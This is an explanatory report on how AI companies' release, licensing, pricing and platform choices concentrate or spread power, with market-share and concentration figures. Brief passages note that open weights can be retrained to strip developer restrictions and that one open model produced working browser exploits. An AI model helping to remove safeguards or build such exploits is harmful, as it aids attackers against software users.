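# How product and platform design affects concentration of power over AI

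## What power over AI is, which design choices affect it, and how to measure it

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few people or organisations decide who can use AI, build with it, profit from it or set rules for it. Governments hold some of this power through law, procurement and export controls. Much of the rest belongs to the companies that train AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and to the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

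AI companies exercise part of their power through ordinary product decisions. A company that has trained a model must choose whether to publish it or keep it on its own computers, who can use the strongest version, what to charge, what other businesses may build on it and how easily customers can leave. Each of these is a design lever, meaning a choice about a product or platform that its maker can change without a new law. Companies usually defend these choices on grounds of safety, cost or convenience, often with good reason, but the choices still shift power. The main alternative to using design levers is regulation after release, meaning law or enforcement that acts on a product already on the market, such as a competition case.

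### From the chip to the user

The legal article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI runs on, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Making the smallest chips requires lithography machines that cost up to $200 million each, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing capacity. The developer, the company that trains a model, buys or rents that capacity and collects the training data.

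Other businesses mostly use the finished model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. A builder is a company or person that makes a product on top of someone else's model. For example, a small firm might sell solicitors a tool for checking contracts. A solicitor sees only the tool, but her request goes to the builder's server and then through the API to the model, which runs on rented chips in a data centre. Every company on that route can raise its prices, slow its service or refuse to provide it, but the solicitor has a contract only with the builder.

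Some firms operate at several points in the chain. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its own products. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also describes two kinds of intermediary. Inference providers run models, often those of other companies, and charge for each request. Aggregators such as OpenRouter give a builder one connection to hundreds of models and charge a fee of about 5 per cent.

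The most important part of this chain is the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and used to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the files that store them and enough computing power can run the model without an account or the developer's permission. They can also train it further, for example to remove restrictions the developer put in. The developer cannot switch off such a copy and may never learn that it exists. In early 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and someone leaked them within about a week.

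A developer that keeps its weights private sells hosted access, which means customers use the model through an app or API and receive only its answers. The developer can change the model, the price or the terms, and close accounts. A developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download them, sometimes under licence conditions, and gives up most of that control. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 competing providers serving some open models, whereas the creator of a closed model decides who may sell it.

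### Use, development, profits and decisions

Companies often describe wide access to their products as "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the word. Democratising use means enabling more people to work with AI systems. Democratising development means enabling more people to help design, modify and study them. Democratising profits means sharing them with the wider population instead of a handful of shareholders, for instance through taxation or a binding promise to give away windfall gains. Democratising governance means giving more people a say in how AI is used, developed and shared, and in how to balance its risks against its benefits.

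A single product choice, such as offering a free hosted chatbot, can spread the use of AI while concentrating decisions about it. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and most of them paid almost nothing. These users get a convenient service and come to depend on it, but none of them has a vote on what the model refuses to do, which version the company will retire or what the free tier will include next year. As the service grows, such decisions affect hundreds of millions more people, but the number of people who make them stays the same.

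Publishing a model's weights can spread control over AI, but it doesn't settle who should make decisions about it. Stability AI alone decided, on everyone's behalf, to let anyone download its image model Stable Diffusion, and it could not reverse the release. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, objected to a "centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues point out that his argument was about spreading control over AI and left open who should make a decision as weighty as the release itself.

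The four aims can also conflict when democratic governance restricts use. An AI system for discovering drugs can help its users find new toxins, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need it. A licensed laboratory could run the system, and the public could still receive the medicines. If a fair public process chose that arrangement, governance would be democratic even though few people could use the system. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance precedence over the other three aims, arguing that more access is good only where it agrees with the interests and values of those affected.

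Their ranking is hard to apply in practice because it presupposes a process through which the affected people can decide, and no such process exists for most product choices. Seger and colleagues list candidates, including citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, and note that Meta has run deliberations of this kind on a near-global scale. Until such bodies have authority over a release or a price, the company decides, including whether to wait. The fourfold division is still useful for judging a design lever, because a company can truthfully report progress in widening use while giving up no control over decisions.

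### Product decisions as rules

The idea that design can govern people is older than AI. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical arrangements can settle who may do what as firmly as a law. His best-known example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said kept out buses and therefore kept the poorer and Black New Yorkers who rode them away from a public beach. Historians have since disputed both the intention and the effect, but the general argument does not depend on this example. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied the argument to software. He wrote that code regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms, and often needs no enforcement because it makes the forbidden act impossible. For example, a customer with hosted access to a model cannot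 copy its weights because the interface offers no way to do it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, applies similar reasoning to AI companies and calls the result private governance. He considers the danger greatest where people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have nowhere to appeal.

Most of this rule-making happens through five decisions. The form of release determines who holds the model's weights. Admission rules determine who may use a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, when its developer does not offer it to everyone. Price and ease of use determine how many people benefit and how many come to depend on one supplier. The terms for builders set what a company may make on top of a model and whether the model's developer may compete with that company. Finally, defaults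 and exits determine which assistant a phone or office program opens first and what a customer loses by leaving.

### How to measure concentration

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred firms with 1 per cent each scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

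Suppose that three developers supply all the models in some market, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent:

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, here about 2.6. Now suppose that twenty apps run on these models and that each has 5 per cent of the app market:

20 × 5² = 20 × 25 = 500

The app market's score of 500 reflects real competition, since an app that overcharges will lose customers to the other nineteen. But every app depends on one of the three developers, which the score doesn't measure, so an official who examined only the app market would see no problem. If the apps divide in line with the developers' shares, ten rely on the largest, six on the next and four on the smallest. Grouping the apps by supplier brings the score back to 3,800. When the largest developer doubles its price, ten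 apps with half of all users face the increase on the same day, and competition among the apps doesn't prevent it.

The HHI should therefore be calculated at every layer. Even then, it reflects only how sales are divided among suppliers, not what a supplier could do to its customers. Three further tests help assess that.

A supplier that hosts a model can cut off the service or alter it. Alterations are easier to overlook. A developer that updates a model without changing its name may disrupt a product that a builder tested on the old version. Buying through several channels protects the builder only partly. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the three big clouds, so a builder can switch channels if one cloud fails, but it needs another model ready in case Anthropic withdraws the one it uses.

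Switching time should be measured up to the point where the replacement works as well as the original, which can take far longer than connecting to it. An aggregator may reduce the connection to a small change in the code, but the builder must still rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and get its security staff to approve the new supplier. For a private user, the obstacle may be accumulated history. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, warn that people cannot take the context an assistant has built up about them to a competitor, and suggest that dominant platforms should have to provide a complete export. A builder can compare its estimated switching time with the notice period in its contract. If the supplier may withdraw a model on 30 days' notice and replacing it takes 90 days, the builder will be without a working product for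 60 days.

The remaining test is whether customers multi-home, meaning they use several competing providers at once. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of those firms sent over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model, which the researchers interpret as a sign of experimentation. The study also counts models rather than suppliers, so it would include a firm that alternated between two models from the same developer. Among consumers, Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that 20 per cent of chatbot users had at least two apps in use by the end of 2025, up from 5 per cent two years before. Even a little-used second account makes switching easier, because its owner has already done part of the work, but simply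 counting customers with two suppliers will overstate their independence.

### Where concentration stood in late 2026

The market for models has opened up, as measured by the number of capable suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tracks the "AI economic frontier", meaning the best performance available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. The total number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period, and developers typically stayed at the frontier for only a few months.

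Eight developers is a small number, and the OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, with nearly all leading models coming from the United States or China. The OECD counts a developer as being at the frontier if it offers good value at some price, even a low one, so the count does not mean that eight companies can match the most capable model. Falling prices per unit of text also may not reduce the total bill, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more text per task.

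Usage is more concentrated than supply, but how much more depends on what is counted. The most recent detailed figures are in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of the traffic analyst Similarweb's estimates of web visits to seven general-purpose assistants. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* gives estimates of shares of monthly users by the research firm Sensor Tower. The Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) summarises a study by the agency Graphite that counts visits through mobile apps as well as on the web. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts how often people click through from a chatbot to another website. The HHI column below is calculated from the published shares.

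| What is counted | Source | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, October 2026 | Momentic | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | about 3,970 |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | Business Standard | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,060 |
| Web and app visits, July–September 2026 | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | about 6,720 |
| Clicks to other sites, April 2026 | Statcounter | 76.9% | 9% | – | at least 5,980 |

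All four results are well above the 1,800 line, but the highest is more than double the lowest. App traffic explains much of the gap. Graphite put ChatGPT's visits in September at 61 billion, while Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) gives 5.9 billion for the web alone. This implies that roughly nine in ten visits came through the app, so people who have ChatGPT on their phones evidently open it very often. Unlike a count of visits, a count of users gives someone who opens it every day the same weight as someone who opens it once a month.

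Web visits are the best guide to the direction of change because the series is long and its method is public. On Momentic's figures, ChatGPT's share fell from 76.5 per cent in February 2025 to 56.6 per cent in October 2026, which lowers the HHI from about 6,040 to 3,970. The share reached a low of 53.7 per cent in May 2026 and then rose somewhat. The series omits Meta AI inside Meta's apps and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao, and it understates use of Microsoft's Copilot, which people mostly use within Windows and Office.

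None of these numbers covers what builders buy through APIs, where firms can rank quite differently. Küsters and Kullas cite a mid-2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Claude had 42 per cent of the market for writing code and OpenAI had 21 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point during 2025. A regulator or customer who needs one figure for "the AI market" will therefore have to specify which market they mean.

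Market shares also leave out influence that no one pays for, such as a company's weight in lawmaking or its hold over academic research. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track this wider kind of power by comparing technology companies, governments, universities and civil society in pairs. For each pair, it would record the resources one side has, the means by which it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and how strongly, and the burden on each side of exerting power or resisting it. On a smaller scale, between a developer and a builder, the resource is the model, one means is a change of terms, and the builder's burden in resisting is having to move elsewhere. The index is still a concept with no measurements, and the proposal recommends that panels of experts choose the indicators over several rounds. The aim is to reveal shifts over time rather than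 to reach a score of zero, since governments, for example, ought to have more power than companies to make regulations.

### Do compute and capital settle the matter?

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and the money to pay for it. A serious objection to studying product design is that if a few companies control both, they will hold the power whatever APIs or default settings their products have. This view rests on what Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, called the "Big Compute" paradigm, the belief that more compute makes better models and that the best models will therefore come from the few organisations that can afford the largest data centres.

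Evidence from the lower layers of the chain supports the objection. Küsters and Kullas put Nvidia's share of AI chips at between 80 and 92 per cent, depending on the segment, which means an HHI of at least 6,400. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is a further barrier, because developers who have written for it must do substantial re-engineering to move to other chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 per cent of the cloud market in mid-2025. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Openness at higher layers does not change this. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that even freely downloadable models must run on chips, and usually in a cloud, owned by companies that can favour their own products over those of dependent rivals (self-preferencing).

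The objection fits events at the model layer since 2024 less well. Küsters and Kullas had expected a market in which the winner takes most, but two years later they found the market for models markedly more competitive, even though Nvidia's position had strengthened. If concentration simply passed up the chain, competition among models should not have increased as Nvidia grew stronger. One explanation is that Nvidia sells to many rival developers, so its dominance earns it very large profits without letting it choose the winner among them. Another is that models have become cheaper to train and run. DeepSeek trained the model behind its 2025 breakthrough for a reported $5.6 million, and the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Such savings make existing abilities cheap sooner than they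 make the next frontier affordable, and Küsters and Kullas caution that the capital needs of new models could concentrate the market again.

The best evidence that products matter in their own right, apart from the supply of compute, comes from a study of OpenRouter by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Küsters and Kullas summarise. It found that closed models took 80 per cent of monthly usage at about six times the average price of open ones. Customers often chose a closed model even where an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated the forgone savings at $24.8 billion for 2025. Brand, habit and switching costs can explain these choices, and a developer influences all three through design. Chip supply cannot explain them, because any builder on OpenRouter could select either kind of model through the same connection. The estimate should be treated with some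 caution, because OpenRouter handles about 1 per cent of the world's model usage and benchmarks may miss qualities, such as reliability, that customers gladly pay for.

Evidence from consumer markets is mixed on how much design matters apart from capital and distribution. Anthropic's share of web visits rose from 2.3 to 11.7 per cent in the year to October 2026, although it does not own a major cloud. Its design and marketing succeeded, but capital made that possible, since Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company and supplies much of its computing. Gemini's share also grew, and Infobae attributes much of the rise to distribution through Google's other products. Building the assistant into those products had a strong effect because Google already owned them.

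On this evidence, capital and compute largely determine who can train a frontier model, and changes to apps or APIs will not raise the number of such companies from eight to eighty. But a developer can change how much power it has over the people who build on and use its models. That power depends on whether customers hold the weights, can move their data and have a tested alternative. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over access to the model, but this does not reduce the power of whoever owns the data centre.

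## Choosing the form of release: hosted access or open weights

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, which differ in what outsiders receive and therefore in how much control the developer keeps after release.

### From fully closed to fully open

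People outside the developer cannot use a fully closed model and may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen started at this level. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies misuse between them. Solaiman then divides hosted access into two levels, one through an app or website and the other through an API. An API sometimes also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The fifth level, downloadable models, corresponds to open weights. A fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation. BigScience, a project of 1,000 or more researchers, released its language model BLOOM this way.

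| Form of release | Who sets the price | Who can monitor use | Who can alter the model | Who can copy it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nobody outside can buy it | Developer | Developer | Developer | Outsiders never had it |
| Staged, ending in open weights | Developer, later each host | Developer, later whoever runs a copy | Developer, later anyone | Developer, later anyone | Only the stages still to come |
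| App or website | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| API | Developer | Developer, and builders for their own users | Developer; customers only with its tools | Developer | Yes |
| Open weights | Each host | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, within the licence | Anyone, within the licence | No |
| Fully open | Each host | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, who can also retrain it from scratch | Anyone | No |

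For those building products on a model, the most important advantage of open weights is usually that a copy on their own server keeps working even if the developer goes bankrupt. But when someone finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it.

A developer can also limit any of the middle levels to people it has approved. Solaiman considers this unreliable for downloadable models, because an approved user can pass the files on. Weights can also leak before the developer means to publish them. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Approval works better for hosted models, where the developer can revoke it, but Solaiman notes that the developer then keeps making decisions that concentrate power.

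In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane called size a very imprecise control because the smaller models were generally worse, not just at writing fake news.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai used a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security holes (Anthropic's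 programme is Project Glasswing). A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but once the weights are released, the developer has no more control over them than if it had released them on the first day.

### Structured access

As an alternative to publishing a model's weights, Shevlane proposes structured access, which lets people use the model without possessing it. He notes that weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Publication gives people both, while structured access gives them only certain uses of the tool.

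A developer that wants to limit how its model is used needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy from its answers. Both sets are far easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's computers.

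OpenAI's GPT-3 was Shevlane's main example. OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others and judged the rest case by case. A builder could make a tutor that answered only mathematics questions by attaching a few sample exchanges to each request, including one where the tutor declined a question about an election. If the builder later turned the tutor into a general chatbot, OpenAI could notice the change in the requests and block the chatbot.

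Publishing only part of a model doesn't let the developer control how people use it, as hosted access can. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Some users couldn't use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could run the full chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure gives users enough knowledge for good uses without also allowing bad ones.

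One objection to structured access is that it puts the developer in charge of everyone else, but Shevlane answers that the developer doesn't have to make the access decisions. Governments could set standards for which capabilities to offer to whom, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Independent civil society bodies could set them instead. He also proposes a shared repository that would host models from many developers, with a single expert body deciding on access to each.

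He then questions whether publishing a model distributes power, using a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as she likes, but no power over how others use it and no say in common rules. Publication may also benefit people who are already powerful the most. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, and an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor her boss.

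The first answer shows that structured access doesn't require centralised decisions, but the developer keeps authority over access unless an outside body has it. A government with that authority gains a power of its own, which it could use to exclude critics or foreign rivals. The second answer omits a benefit that Hohfeld called immunity, meaning that someone else lacks the power to change your position. A hospital with its own copy of a model can't control how others use the model, but no supplier can switch off that copy.

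*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of release between hosted access and open weights. The user would run the model on her own computer but would need the owner's permission for every request. Her software would compute a short code from the input and send it to the owner, who would return a token valid only for that input. The model would answer normally with the token and poorly without it.

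A user who holds the model's files can edit them, so if the model merely checks the token before answering, she can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They also prove that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because with enough answers the attacker can learn to imitate the model. Their working version relies on hidden fingerprints that identify a model and on financial penalties for misuse. This design would keep data on the user's own machines, which matters to hospitals and banks. But the model's owner can still cut the user off by refusing a token, so the design offers little more than an API to a builder worried about losing its supplier.

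### Who supplies open models

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured how open weights have changed the distribution of power among developers. They used the complete download logs of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which gave the team access to records that outsiders cannot see.

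Raw download counts are misleading because much of the traffic is automatic. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads, or 2.2 billion. Automatic downloads can also inflate the counts of old models. vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads a small 2022 model from Meta whenever its tests run, though hardly anyone uses that model. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. Trained annotators also recorded the licence, training data and other details of 2,875 models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

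Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers for more than 90 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, started between 3,000 and 6,000 in 2021, depending on whether it was calculated by country or by developer. Then Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, and thousands of hobbyists and small groups began to adapt it, often to produce particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from about 20 per cent to more than half.

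| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' models | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users' models | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Community groups' models | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities' models | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Models with available training data | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Models with no documented licence | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |

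China overtook the United States in the study's final year. Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had about 14 per cent. But unaffiliated users and international online groups, which the study does not assign to any country, had 57.6 per cent, so a 1.3-point lead is weak evidence of which country's developers people rely on most.

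The decline of the companies is also smaller than it looks. The most downloaded publisher of that year, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, was lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models into formats that run well on personal computers. Together with two similar groups, it had over 22 per cent. These intermediaries make open models usable for many more people and influence which models those people see, but they depend on others to train the models. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore credit downloads of an adapted model to the developer of the original. Concentration among models, developers and countries fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025.

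Downloaded models also became less open. By 2025, fewer than 40 per cent of downloads were of models with available training data, half the earlier share. This is partly because demand shifted from small models for classifying and searching text, which made up most downloads in 2022, to chatbots and image generators, whose makers are more secretive. Whatever the cause, users are now more likely to have a model whose training data they cannot trace.

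Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are only a proxy for use. A student who downloads a model and never opens it counts as much as a cloud company that downloads it once and serves it to a million customers. The download logs are therefore better evidence of who publishes models that people want than of who controls the everyday use of those models.

### Licences that are open up to a size

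Anyone who downloads a model still has to follow its licence. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both originally written for software, permit almost any use. According to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), DeepSeek's choice of MIT for its R1 model led many Chinese developers to adopt one of the two in 2025. In 2026 Google and Meta also moved to Apache 2.0, but several leading Chinese developers switched to more restrictive licences.

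Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Brand and Lambert reproduce the clause that distinguishes it from the MIT licence. The clause applies to any licensee that runs a "Model as a Service" business and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review before using the Software" for any commercial purpose. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, subject only to a requirement to be reasonable.

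The rest of the licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word, according to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of it by the Italian technology company noze. A Model as a Service business is one that gives others access to the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. It also excludes finished products with the model built into particular features, so a large retailer could build GLM-5.3 into its own shopping assistant without a review. A start-up with $200 million in revenue could rent out the model without a review, but Amazon would need one to sell the same service, because the threshold counts all of a company's revenue and not just its income from AI.

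The cases in between are uncertain. Brand and Lambert point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", whereas the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. A small host partly owned by a large technology company may not know whether it is over the threshold, and its lawyers may advise it to choose another model.

Z.ai has a plausible safety reason for the clause, since a few giant clouds could give very many people access to a model with strong hacking skills. But a criminal who downloads the weights faces no review, and neither does a careless small host. The clause also lets Z.ai, which sells access to GLM-5.3 itself, delay its largest potential competitors. It stops the biggest clouds from taking over the business of serving the model without Z.ai's permission, but it also gives one developer a veto over them.

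Other licences restrict more companies. Brand and Lambert report that the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires anyone who sells inference or fine-tuning to sign a commercial agreement, and that MiniMax M3's licence requires one above a revenue threshold and prohibits certain uses. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the standard MIT licence. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the full model, though Flash's smaller size probably explains much of the difference.

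Such terms put a model outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which is the most widely cited one. As *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it and share it. Developers don't have to publish the training data, but they must describe it in sufficient detail. A model that is free to download can therefore fail the definition both because its licence restricts use and because its developer discloses too little about the training data.

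### Do open weights spread power?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), the best-known critique of open AI, Widder, West and Whittaker found that companies use the word "open" loosely and often as marketing. In the 2024 *Nature* version, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they examined the ingredients of an AI system: models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, but argue that it does not by itself disturb the concentration of power, because a few companies still control most of the other ingredients needed to compete.

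Openness can even help those companies. Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, the free software framework that Meta created and many researchers use to build models. Whoever controls such a framework can influence the methods and standards that others adopt, and can benefit from improvements that volunteers make.

The size of the best open models supports the critique. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 753 gigabytes, so running a single copy requires at least ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression can cut this by half or more, but an ordinary household or small charity will still depend on a host. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to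 406 million, so most downloads were still of models small enough to run on a laptop.

Defenders of open models can point to the growing number of companies that make them. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#23)*, recall that many observers, including Lambert, had expected rising costs to drive most developers out by 2026 or 2027. Instead, more companies are training strong models and more are releasing them. However, the same article puts the total cost at hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, so the newcomers are mostly large companies or firms with rich investors. In hardware, Noze notes that GLM-5.3 came with instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, which gives hosts a second chip supplier.

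Another reply is that builders benefit from being independent of a supplier even when the supplier's industry stays concentrated. Suppose a builder uses an open model through a commercial host, and the host doubles its price. The builder can move to another host that runs the same weights, without rewriting its instructions or repeating most of its tests. With a closed model, it would have to switch to a different model. This reply is about who can keep using models, so it is compatible with the critique, which is mainly about who can train them.

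That independence also makes a dangerous release permanent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study that tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the vulnerability. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai had tested and hardened the model before publishing it, but could do nothing about the copies afterwards.

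Closed models can also do such work, and do it better. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws in 869 tasks. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 within six hours, compared with 247 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend judging marginal risk, meaning the harm that openness adds to what people could already do with closed models and existing tools. For GLM-5.3, most of the added risk comes from attackers whom a hosted provider would refuse or detect. They may be few, but they include the people the provider's safeguards are meant to stop.

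### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of an open alternative depends on how good it is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trail closed ones, using an index with a constant scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each open model's lag is how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

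On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A builder that keeps one open model for a year will therefore fall much further behind than the lag at launch suggests.

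Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. On its index, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identified GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking and cyber defence. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. All these estimates leave out models that closed developers have not yet released.

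Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could widen to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones. The article gives two causes: tighter US limits on renting advanced chips and better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. If the forecast is right, it strengthens Widder and colleagues' critique, because the supply of good open models would depend on chips and closed models that others control.

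An open model's lag of several months matters little to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices, but it matters a lot to a software company whose competitors use the latest coding model, or to a bank whose attackers use it. For these customers, an open model may be a useful backup but not a full replacement.

### How openness fails

An open release covers one version of a model, and the developer can close the next. OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2 but offered GPT-3 only through its own service. Z.ai's licence change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 was milder. Companies above the threshold can keep using GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but it will fall further behind with every new release. A company planning to depend on a series of open models should check whether the developer has promised anything about future versions, and whether it could switch to another developer's open model.

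Openness also does less for competition if almost everyone uses the same host. Suppose eleven companies serve an open model, one with 60 per cent of the requests and the other ten with 4 per cent each. The HHI for hosting is 60² + 10 × 4² = 3,760, about as high as for three developers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market. The leading host can monitor most of the use and refuse customers, much like the owner of a closed model. Its position is weaker than the owner's because a rival can offer the identical model as soon as it has enough chips. This limits the leading host only while smaller hosts have spare capacity, so a regulator should look at capacity as well as the number of hosts. Adoption of the open models themselves is also "brutally concentrated", according to Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, even though far more developers offer open models than closed ones.

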